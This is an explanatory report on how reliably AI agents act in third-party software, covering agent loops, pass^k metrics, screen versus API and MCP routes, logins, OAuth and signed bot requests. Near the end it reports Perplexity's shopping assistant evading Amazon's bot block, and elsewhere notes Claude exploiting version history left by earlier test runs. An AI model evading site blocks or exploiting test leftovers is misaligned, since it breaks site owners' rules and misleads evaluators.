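# How reliably AI agents can act in software their developers do not control

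## What changes when the agent does not control the software

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. An action may be a command, a click on a button or a request to an online service. Companies now sell agents for ordinary office work, such as updating records, answering mail and placing orders. Much of that work takes place in third-party software, which someone other than the agent's developer and operator runs or owns, such as a customer database rented from a software company or a supplier's ordering site. The agent's developer cannot reset, freeze or inspect this software, and its owner can redesign it or shut the agent out at any time. Yet much of the evidence on how well agents work comes from controlled environments, which a developer or tester can reset, freeze, inspect and change.

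### The agent loop

The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, turns that text into actions and brings back the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it calls a tool, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and control then returns to the user.

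One request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. The prompt grows with each call, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness also manages memory. Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items once it passes a length threshold. The agent loses any detail left out of that list unless it looks the detail up again.

An agent that works through a screen runs the same loop with different actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for screen control by its model Claude, lists 17, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a pixel position, typing and waiting. Claude has no direct connection to the computer. It requests a click at certain coordinates, and the developer's program performs the click and returns the result, with a new screenshot when Claude asks for one. Claude can request several actions at once. Anthropic tells developers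 to run these in order and stop at the first failure, because typed text goes wherever the previous click put the cursor. Its sample harness also limits the number of cycles so that a stuck agent does not keep running up costs.

An agent cannot see the full result of its actions. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) models the computer as having a full state, which each action changes in a partly random way. The agent receives only an observation of that state, such as a screenshot. A page can look saved when the server has rejected the change. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked and continues without checking.

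The loop also ends when the model stops requesting actions, even if the task is unfinished. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trajectory of a run (the record of observations and actions in one complete attempt at a task) from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its run by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The guide also points out that testing "an agent" means testing a model and a harness together, so a reliability figure for a model alone means little.

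### From a spare computer to the user's own accounts

The first general computer-use products already used this loop in 2024. The larger change since then is whose computer and accounts the agent acts on.

Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a public beta in October 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Developers had to supply the machine the model would use, as Willison (2024) noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. A disposable machine was the obvious choice, and Anthropic's sample implementation runs in a container, a sealed-off system that a developer can delete and recreate in moments.

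OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025. It filled in forms and placed orders through a browser in the cloud, according to VentureBeat, and OpenAI offered it as a research preview to US subscribers of its Pro plan. That July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it said worked on "its own computer" (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in MIT's AI Agent Index, this was a hosted virtual machine, not the user's computer. But ChatGPT agent could also connect to the user's Gmail and GitHub accounts, which were not disposable like the virtual machine.

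During 2026, agents also moved onto the user's own machine. In the spring, Codex gained the ability to operate other programs on a PC. Competitors such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork already offered this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*. ChatGPT Work, released in mid-2026, uses local files and programs directly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page directs users to ChatGPT Work.

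OpenAI announced Dots in late September (Bonifacic, 2026, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, Engadget). Dots are always on and can start work in a computer and connected apps on their own initiative, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026). On 19 November, Google's Gemini app for Mac began to navigate programs and websites for its users (Friedman, 2026, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*).

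A day later, *Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Apple is building its own agent and adding stricter warnings to macOS 27.3 for other companies' computer-use tools. Because Apple owns the operating system, it can add such warnings for every agent that runs on it, and the developers of those agents can only adapt.

### What control consists of

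A coding agent that works in its developer's own container is the easy case. The table compares it with an agent that works in a rented customer database, an inbox and a supplier's website.

| What control gives | Developer's own container | Customer database | Inbox | Supplier's website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known starting state | The developer writes it, file by file | Colleagues may have edited it a minute ago | New mail arrives during the run | It depends on stock, other buyers and earlier orders |
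| Reset | Delete the container and start another | Someone can change a field back, but notices it triggered have gone out | A delivered message stays delivered | Possible only where the supplier allows cancellation |
| Fixed versions | The developer pins every program | The vendor updates on its own schedule | The mail provider does too | The supplier can redesign a page overnight |
| Access to the underlying data | Every file, log and process | Whatever the vendor exposes to this account | The messages, but not what recipients did with them | Whatever the pages show |
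| The right to act | The developer's own | The employer grants it, within the vendor's terms | The account holder grants it, within the provider's terms | The supplier decides, and can block automated visitors |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues define a task as an initial state paired with an instruction. By that definition, an agent given the same instruction in a live inbox on Monday and again on Tuesday has attempted two different tasks, because the inbox has changed in between. If the agent fails on Tuesday, the cause may be the changed inbox or the agent itself.

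Without a reset between runs, earlier runs also affect later ones. Anthropic advises testers to start every run from a clean environment. In its own work, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some coding tasks by reading the version history left by previous runs. Leftovers can also hurt performance. If several runs fail because the same machine ran short of memory, those failures count as one piece of evidence, not several. Every run in a supplier's ordering system leaves something behind that nobody on the agent's side can clear away.

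Verifying what an agent did requires access to the software's data. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The agent can read and change the database only through an API (an application programming interface, through which programs exchange structured requests and replies), but the testers can see all of it. They wrote each task so that only one final database is correct, and after the conversation they compare the actual database with that one. This check is fast and objective but incomplete. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it issues a refund without first asking the customer to confirm. A developer whose agent acts on a supplier's website cannot make even this comparison, because the developer sees only the confirmation page and perhaps an email.

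These losses matter enough in practice that testers put a great deal of work into building their own services to avoid them. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of long office tasks from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, runs on 31 web services that the group hosts itself, including imitations of email, banking and team chat. The group says it avoids live sites because they change their layout, block bots and accumulate histories that no one can reproduce. The resulting tests are repeatable, but they run on imitations rather than the live sites.

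Even a coding agent acts outside the controlled environment more often than one might expect from its container. Bolin explains that the sandbox Codex describes to its model covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and data to language models, have to enforce their own limits. Such a server can even change its list of tools mid-conversation. So it is better to judge control by each action's target than by the agent. A coding agent that edits a file and then opens a ticket in a customer's issue tracker has full control over the first action and almost none over the second.

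### A delivery to move

In an invented example, a company sells kitchen equipment, which its supplier delivers directly to customers. A café emails to ask whether Thursday's delivery can come the following Tuesday. To handle the request, which would take a person a few minutes, the company's agent has to change the date in the customer record, rebook the delivery on the supplier's portal, move the entry in the shared calendar and then send the café a confirmation.

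The agent's developer owns none of this software, and nothing makes the four changes succeed or fail together. Suppose the agent updates the customer record first and then finds that the portal has no room on Tuesday. The record now lists Tuesday, but the van still comes on Thursday. In a container, the harness could discard everything and start again. Here, the half-finished change stays in the company's live systems until someone repairs it. Any colleague who opens the record in the meantime will expect the van on Tuesday, and so will the café if the agent has already sent the confirmation.

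The café may also write again during the run to say that Wednesday would be better. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes tasks in which new messages arrive mid-run and change what the agent should do.

A run of this task succeeds only if all four parts are right. An agent that gets each part right 95% of the time, with independent errors, completes the whole task about 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). Whether a company can accept that rate depends on how the failures are distributed.

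### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. Two further measures describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task k times:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where people expect the same result every time.

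If an agent succeeds at a task with chance p and the runs are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. Both equal p when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. With p = 0.75 and three runs, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%.

Nobody knows p, so testers run the task n times and count the successes, c. Writing C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a, Yao and colleagues use these estimates for each task and then average over tasks:

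pass^k ≈ C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.467. Every group of three includes at least one success because only two runs failed, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1.

The formula gives less than 0.8 cubed, which is 0.512, because it draws runs without putting them back. The first run is a success with chance 8/10, the second with chance 7/9 if the first succeeded, and the third with chance 6/8 if both did. Groups of three drawn from observed runs are not the same as three future runs, a distinction that *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes for pass@k and that also applies here. Over many repeated evaluations, though, the estimates average out to the right value. An agent whose true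 chance is 0.8 will sometimes score 7 out of 10 (an estimate of 0.29) and sometimes 9 (0.70), and the average over all possible results is 0.512. Cubing the observed rate would give about 0.55 on average, which overstates the agent's reliability. The spread between 0.29 and 0.70 also shows how little ten runs of one task can establish.

Suppose two agents repeatedly attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight and never solves the other two. Agent B has a 0.8 chance of solving each task, independently on every attempt.

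| | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

They have the same success rate, but the other two measures rank them in opposite orders. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows more generally that when the chance of success, p, varies with something that repeated runs share, such as the difficulty of the task, pass^k is the average of p^k, which is never smaller than the kth power of the average p. So if two agents have the same success rate, the one with more uneven abilities has the higher pass^k.

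That is right for someone deciding what to hand over, though it is counterintuitive. The company can find out which two tasks agent A fails and leave them to its staff. Agent B could fail on any delivery, so someone has to check them all. Real agents lie somewhere between the two, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also sort tasks into those an agent solves every time, some of the time and never, which is more useful to a buyer than a single average.

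Pass@k suits work where someone can make several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code that automatic tests can check. It is a poor guide to moving a delivery, because the second attempt starts from whatever the first one left in the portal, and the café may already have a wrong confirmation. Pass^k is closer to what the company needs to know, but it also requires k runs from the same starting state, which means resetting the software between runs. A developer can measure pass^k cleanly only in an environment they control, and must then show that the result holds on the supplier's real website.

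## Choosing how the agent reaches the software: screen, page structure or API

Before the agent can move the café's delivery, its developer has to decide how it will reach the supplier's portal. The agent could look at screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard, or it could read the page's underlying structure, where the browser holds the controls as text. If the supplier documents an API, the agent could use that instead of the page, and if someone offers the portal's functions as MCP tools, it could call those. The choice strongly affects how often the agent succeeds. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, completed 83.1% of short web tasks when it had the page's structure and 48.9% when it had only screenshots.

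### One date change by four routes

Suppose the delivery is due on Thursday 10 December 2026 and the agent has to move it to Tuesday 15 December.

| | Screenshots | Page structure | Documented API | Tools over MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | A picture of the order page | A text list of controls, including a date field and a Save button | The order as named data fields | A list of tools and the arguments each one takes |
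| What it sends | Clicks at pixel positions, and keystrokes | Commands to numbered controls: fill field 31, press button 34 | A request that sets the order's date to 2026-12-15 | A call to a tool such as "reschedule_delivery", with an order number and a date |
| What comes back | Another screenshot | A fresh list, with the field's current value | A status code, and often the updated order | A result, or a message marked as an error |
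| What the owner can change without notice | Layout, wording, pop-ups | Labels, and how the page nests its controls | Fields, rules and usage limits, unless the owner has promised notice | The tools, their descriptions and what they do |
| How an error shows | Red text, a grey square in the calendar, or nothing at all | A missing or disabled control, or a message somewhere in the list | An error code, usually with a reason | A message meant for the model to read |

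A model working from screenshots must turn "the square for 15 December" into a pair of coordinates, a step researchers call grounding. A click one row too low selects 22 December, which the portal also accepts. Guan and colleagues describe a similar error. GPT-5 mini had to drag the role "Editor" from one list to another, but it grabbed the row above and moved "Admin" instead. It later moved Editor as well but did not move Admin back.

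The harness can also cause misplaced clicks. For example, Gemini models give positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the harness has to convert them into pixels. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested the software that delivers clicks and keystrokes and found several input errors in widely used tools.

An agent that reads a page's structure does not need screen coordinates. The browser turns the page's code into a tree of elements, and from that it builds an accessibility tree, a structured list of controls for screen readers. Each entry has a role, a name and often a value, such as a field called "Delivery date" that holds 10 December. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenGCUA* that a program can read from this tree whether a button is enabled, which it cannot easily do from a picture. The tree is more complete in some applications than in others. If the supplier's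 calendar is an unlabelled drawing, the tree may have no entry for 15 December.

An API request identifies the order and the date in a fixed format, so the agent doesn't have to read a calendar or interpret a date like 10/12, which on a web page could mean 10 December or 12 October. But the API will still carry out a well-formed request for the wrong order.

A developer could also copy the requests that the portal's own page sends to the supplier's servers, even if the supplier has never documented them. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) argues for agents that discover such interfaces and share them with one another. But the supplier has not promised to keep these requests working and may not permit outsiders to use them.

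### How MCP works

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the harness contains a client that connects to it. The server may belong to the supplier, or to somebody who has wrapped the supplier's API, in which case one more party can change or break it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) sets out the exchange:

1. The client requests the list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and a schema, which defines the arguments and their types.
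2. The harness puts the list in front of the model. The client in *MCPWorld* (2025), a test environment for computer-use agents, presents these tools in the same format as the harness's own.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the call.
4. The server checks the arguments, does the work and returns the result.

Errors come in two kinds. A malformed request, or a call to a tool that does not exist, produces a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. A date that the supplier's rules exclude produces an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation. The specification's example, which would also suit the café, is a message that the departure date must be in the future, along with today's date. Clients should pass such messages to the model so that it can correct the call.

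In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) released a version without sessions, in which servers handle each request independently. If a job has state to keep between calls, such as a half-finished booking, the server issues an identifier that the model has to include in each later call. An agent whose harness shortens its history could lose that identifier. The new version also lets a server interrupt a call to get an answer from the user. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. A supplier could use this to have the user confirm a rebooking fee.

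The project also promises to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a protocol feature and removing it. This promise covers the form of the messages, so the supplier can still change its tools. A client that works from a stored copy of the tool list may miss such a change. The supplier can even change what a tool does without changing its name or arguments, for example by making it email the customer after each change it makes.

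### What page structure is worth

ComponentBench, published in August 2026, tests whether agents can operate a single control on a web page. It covers 97 types of control, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable tables, in 2,910 tasks. In one task, the agent must filter only the table called "Invoices" on a page with three similar tables. The human testers usually needed two steps and took 4.8 seconds on average. Agents get 20 steps, and a program checks the final state of the control. If a task requires the agent to press Save or Apply, selecting a date without pressing the button does not count.

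Guan and colleagues ran the same tasks in four modes:

- Pixel gives the model a screenshot, and the model replies with coordinates.
- Set-of-Marks adds numbered labels to the controls in the screenshot, and the model refers to the numbers.
- AX-tree gives a screenshot together with the accessibility tree, and the model refers to entries in the tree.
- Browser-Use is a separate open-source framework that supplies the page's elements and a richer set of commands.

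| Share of tasks completed (%) | Pixel | Set-of-Marks | AX-tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5 | 54.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 87.0 |

Browser-Use came first for every model, but it can perform up to four actions per step, so it had up to 80 actions while the other modes had 20. The other three modes share a harness and make a fairer comparison. Among them, the accessibility tree beat pixels for five of the six models.

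GPT-5.4 was the exception, because which input worked better depended on how cluttered the page was. On uncluttered pages, it completed 86.1% of tasks with pixels and 81.6% with the tree. With medium clutter, it completed 72.6% with pixels and 82.3% with the tree. A supplier's order page, with its menus, notices and rows of similar orders, is probably more like the cluttered pages.

The best route also depends on the type of control. On date and time controls, the models averaged 83.4% with Browser-Use, 76.2% with the tree and 59.4% with pixels. On drag-and-drop controls, they averaged 72.1% with the tree, 57.4% with pixels and only 29.7% with Browser-Use, because its commands act on page elements and cannot reproduce a real drag. If customers of the supplier's portal reschedule deliveries by dragging them across a planning board, Browser-Use could be the worst route for that task, even if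 it is the best for date fields.

Many failures would look like success to a casual observer. In about 20% of the 8,864 failed runs in the three modes that share a harness, the agent lost something temporary, such as an open menu or a selection, before saving it. In another 12%, it never pressed the button that confirms the change. An agent could fail on the café's delivery the same way, by selecting Tuesday and leaving the page without saving.

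These figures come from a single run of each task. To check them, Guan and colleagues ran 278 of the tasks twice with four of the models, in only the Browser-Use and Pixel modes. Browser-Use scored higher for every model in both runs, by an average of 4.8 to 34.2 points. The researchers did not repeat the accessibility-tree mode, so the small overall advantage of pixels for GPT-5.4 is based on one run of each mode. Newer models have since overtaken all six tested. The test pages use popular component libraries, and an accessibility tree may be less helpful on a portal with custom-built controls.

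### Adding tools to an agent that can click

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of whole tasks, gave agents 158 MCP tools for seven applications, including an office suite and a code editor, and let them choose at every step between calling a tool and using the screen. Installing an extension in the code editor, for example, takes at least four steps on the screen but only one tool call.

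The tools helped most when the model was weak at clicking. With a limit of 15 steps, OpenAI's o3 completed 20.4% of tasks with the tools, up from 8.3% without them. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was much better at using the screen, improved from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50 steps. Current models may not gain this much. The test also favoured the tools somewhat, because some of them began as programs that o3 had written to solve the same tasks. Reviewers removed tools that fitted only one task, but a supplier's tools would rarely match a customer's needs so well.

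Jia and colleagues' conclusion that models use tools too little seems too harsh. They base it on the best "tool invocation rate", which was 36.3%. This rate counts a task only if the agent both made the expected choice about using tools and completed the task, so it can never exceed the success rate, which was 43.3% for the same model. About 84% of that model's successes therefore involved the expected choice. The rate provides little information about its choices on the tasks it failed.

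The harness normally showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 158 tools at once, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. With the usual filter on, shuffling the order of the tool descriptions raised the rate from 20.5% to 22.7%. A supplier that adds dozens of tools to its MCP server could therefore lower an agent's success rate even if the tool the agent needs is unchanged, so it is safer for the harness to load only the few tools the job requires.

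APIs have shown a similar benefit on websites. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song and colleagues let agents alternate between a browser and the sites' APIs on WebArena, a set of self-hosted imitation websites. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* reports that these agents outperformed agents that only browsed by more than 24%.

### The time that clicking takes

Agents that work through the screen no longer fail most of the time. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues published timings of such agents on standardised machines. On 50 tasks from OSWorld, a set of mostly short desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% on its low reasoning setting, counting partial credit, and took an average of 90 seconds per task. On 52 of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, it scored 75.0% on its high reasoning setting, at about 15 minutes and $7.39 per task. The study did not test APIs, so it does not show how much time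 or money they would save.

Working through the screen is slow mostly because every step needs a screenshot, a call to the model and a wait for the computer. Sending several actions at once saves time. On its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 127 seconds per OSWorld task when it could send several actions per reply, and 183 seconds when the harness allowed only one. It scored 91.6% either way.

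Shortening each step does not always make an agent faster. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task on low reasoning effort and 268 on medium, because on low effort it kept repeating actions that did not work. Aggarwal and colleagues sped up screenshots, which cut the computer's share of GPT-6 Astra's time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. The total still rose from 89.5 seconds to 99, because screenshots now arrived before the application had redrawn its window. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" dialog, received a screenshot that did not show it, and took a second one 5.8 seconds later.

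The right waiting time on the supplier's portal depends on somebody else's server and can change from hour to hour. A harness that reads the page's structure can wait until the Save button exists. With an API, the agent changes the date by sending one request and getting one reply, and if the reply is an explicit error, the agent can detect at once that it has to do something else.

### What only the page can show

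All of this favours an API where the supplier has one that covers the job. *UItron* (2025) describes agents that use APIs as generally very reliable but limited to predefined functions. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) adds that web APIs offer a far narrower range of actions than web pages do. For example, a supplier's API might let customers look up a delivery but not move it. Many applications have no API, but any application that a person can operate has a screen.

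The page may also carry rules that the API lacks. For example, the calendar might block Tuesdays in the café's district, or a notice might warn that changes after noon cost £20. If the supplier's programmers built those checks only into the page, the API will accept 15 December even though the van will not come. That false success is worse for the company than a failed click, because nobody knows there is anything to fix. Using the API can also skip security checks. *Build the web for agents* points out that an agent with a powerful API key can bypass password prompts and two-factor authentication.

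### Combining the routes

Many agents now use more than one route within a task. *ClawGUI* (2026) describes a simple version that uses commands where an application supports them and the screen everywhere else. In a run from *WeaveBench* (2026), the agent changed some desktop settings by clicking, decided that clicking through the remaining ten would waste time, and set them by command. It also used each route to check the other.

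The model can combine clicks and commands more closely by writing a short program that contains both. OpenAI's developer guide now gives examples of this for GPT-6 Astra. Unlike a batch of clicks, the program can react to what happens while it runs. Zhou and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-6 Astra had to answer an email. Its program copied the draft from the screen, compared it with a saved version and clicked Send only if they matched. For the café, a program could check that 15 December is available, select it, save and read the date back in one call to the model.

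Zhou and colleagues tested their design on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that need no internet access. They ran four of the models in three set-ups. The scores below are partial scores, the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met.

| Partial score (%) | Screen only | Screen and command line | Programs that mix both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
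| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 57.7 |

The last column also includes other changes, such as letting the model decide when it needs a screenshot. Across all eight models in the study, the full design raised the average score from 45.3 to 64.9 and cut the number of steps by about half. Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully completed only 46.3% of tasks, up from 36.6% with the screen alone.

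For each of the four models in the table, more than half of the improvement came with the command line, which gives direct access to files and programs on the machine. The supplier's portal gives its customers no such access. A developer working with third-party websites should therefore expect less than the full improvement, unless an API can replace the command line. Writing programs should still help, since a program can also work on a page's structure. But the program should stop and return control to the model when it meets anything its author did not foresee, because it will not detect a warning it wasn't written to check for.

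### Choosing a route and a fallback

An agent can read an order by one route and change it by another, so it makes sense to choose for each step separately. For a step that changes something, such as the delivery date:

1. List the routes that the supplier offers, and strike out any that it does not permit.
2. Look for an API or MCP tool that can both make the change and read it back. Compare its rules with those on the page, using a test order if the supplier provides one. If the calendar blocks a date, the API should refuse it too. Where the rules match, use the API. Where they differ, have the agent check the page before it sends the request, or do the whole step there.
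3. If there is no suitable API, inspect the accessibility tree. It should contain the date field, its current value, the Save button and any error message. If it does, operate the controls through the tree, and take a screenshot before saving in case the page displays a warning that the tree leaves out.
4. Use coordinates for whatever remains, such as an unlabelled calendar, and confirm the saved value by another route if possible.
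5. Try the candidates on pages as cluttered as the real ones, with the model and harness that will do the work.

Zhou and colleagues use a similar order on people's own computers. Their harness first tries to operate a control through the accessibility tree, then by using coordinates within a particular window. As a last resort, it takes over the visible mouse and keyboard after coordinating with the user.

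The developer also has to decide when the agent may fall back to another route. If a tool has vanished or a button has a new name, the route is broken and the agent can try the next one. If the API returns a message that there are no deliveries on Tuesday, the route is working and the supplier has refused. The agent should then go back to the café or to a colleague, because trying to force the same date through the web page would evade the supplier's rules. After a timeout, the agent doesn't know whether the change went through, so it should read the order's current date by any permitted route that still works before sending the change again.

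## Getting access and keeping it

An agent that can operate every control on the supplier's portal may still never reach the café's order. The supplier may ban automated visitors, the login may require a code from someone's phone, or the session may expire mid-task. A better model won't remove these obstacles, but in a log they look much like the agent's own mistakes.

Suppose the agent tries to move 100 deliveries, one per run. It can't get into the portal on 20 runs, and it completes 76 of the other 80. Its success rate is 76% overall and 95% when it gets in. The company needs the overall rate to know how much work will get done, and the developer needs the 95% rate to decide whether to improve the agent or its access. Retrying may not help, because whatever blocked one run will often block the next.

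### From the terms of use to the expired session

A site's terms of use apply before an agent loads a page, and the agent may never see them. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, states that the Agent Terms in Amazon's terms of use require AI agents to act transparently in its store. An agent can break such a rule in a run that looks perfect, and the user may find out only when the site closes the account. Someone therefore has to read the terms before the first run.

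Sometimes the refusal appears on the screen. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, people who sent Meta's AI assistant Muse to shop on Amazon started seeing a popup in September 2026 that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". An agent that has learned to close cookie notices might close this popup too and continue shopping.

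Sites often don't say when they have blocked a visitor as a bot. A site guesses whether a visitor is a program from clues such as its network address, its browser's description of itself and the speed of its clicks. A suspected program may get an error page, a page that never finishes loading or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In the log, the failure then looks as if the site was down or the agent couldn't find a button. The cause may have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that network addresses can carry a reputation from earlier use, so an agent that works from an office may fail from a rented server. When a CAPTCHA appears, the harness should stop and alert the user, even if the model can solve the puzzle, because solving it would pass off a program as a person.

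At login, a site may ask for a second factor, such as a code sent to the account holder's phone, especially if it doesn't recognise the computer. An agent without access to the second factor can't log in. It may request new codes until the site locks the account, and a reviewer may conclude that the model got stuck in a loop.

Once logged in, the agent has only the permissions of its account. If the account can view deliveries but not change them, the Save button may be grey or missing. The agent could then wrongly tell the café that the delivery can't be moved.

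Rate limits cap how many requests an account or IP address can make in a given period. Agents that reload a page after every click use up the allowance quickly, and agents on the same account share it, so one agent's run can fail because another has used up the limit. An API normally reports the limit with an error code, but a web page might show an empty list of deliveries, which the agent could take to mean that there are none.

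Sessions also expire, either after a fixed time or after a period of inactivity. If the session expires while the agent waits for the café's answer, the agent may press Save and land on the login page. A harness that checks only whether a page loaded will record this as a success. After logging in again, the agent has to check whether the portal saved the date.

Error codes help separate these cases when the software uses them properly. Code 401 means the login or token is missing or no longer valid, 403 means the server refuses the request, and 429 means the agent has sent too many requests. But a 403 may result from a missing permission or a ban on all agents, so the harness should also keep the message that came with it.

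### Permission without a password

A user who gives an agent a password gives it everything the account can do. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated authorization, lets the user grant less. To connect the agent to the company's shared calendar:

1. The developer registers the agent's application with the calendar provider.
2. The application sends the user to the provider's own login page, with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. One scope might cover reading events and another editing them.
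3. The user logs in there, completes any second check and approves the list.
4. The provider issues an access token, a string that the application attaches to each request. The token usually expires soon, and the application may also get a refresh token with which to obtain new ones.
5. The provider checks each request against the token's scopes. The user or the provider can revoke the grant at any time.

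An agent with a calendar token never handles the user's password and can't use the token to send email. Zapier Agents is a product that works through connections to other companies' apps, and the permissions granted to each connected account limit what the agent can do, according to the AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry. These permissions can be broad, though. Permission to edit events usually covers the whole calendar, and the token doesn't record which event the user wanted to move.

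OAuth also requires the software's owner to define the scopes and register the application. An agent working in a browser where the user has already logged in can start without the owner's agreement, and often without the owner's knowledge.

### Signed requests

Browsers identify themselves to sites with a short text called a user-agent string, which any program can copy. Meunier at Cloudflare and Major at Google are working on a proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, that replaces this label with a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. Each request carries the key's address, a signature and a description of what the signature covers. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and can then use that address to recognise, limit or block the agent.

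A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can also start again at a new address.

A signature need only cover the site's name and the address of the keys. If it covers nothing more, anyone who captured the signed request could reuse the signature for a different request to the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The agent can limit the signature to one page and one type of request, but covering the body requires a separate digest. Without one, the signature on a request to move the café's delivery might not cover the new date.

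| | Logged-in browser | OAuth token | Web Bot Auth signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the site can infer | Someone has logged in to this account | The account holder approved this application for these scopes | Someone with a key from this address signed the request |
| What remains unknown | Whether a person or a program is acting | Whether the user wanted this particular change | Whether any user approved anything |
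| How the site can end access | Close the session or the account | Revoke the token | Block the address |

A careful developer would use a token and a signature together where the site supports both.

By late 2026 Web Bot Auth was in use but unfinished. Cloudflare already checks its signatures in its firewall and bot-management products, according to *web-bot-auth*, an online explainer. The explainer recommends letting signatures expire after about a minute. It also lists an Amazon employee as a co-author of the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a related proposal to give each agent a descriptive "card" with fields borrowed from OAuth. The working group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April, but in September the protocol was still a draft. Meunier and Major say some deployments still send an older form of the signature. Other agents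 don't seem to identify themselves at all. The AI Agent Index found no technical identification for Zapier Agents, and Amazon complains that Muse browses without any.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute over access concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can shop for users, including inside their Amazon accounts. According to Amazon's account, as Kaba sets it out, Amazon asked Perplexity in August 2025 to make the assistant identify itself, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

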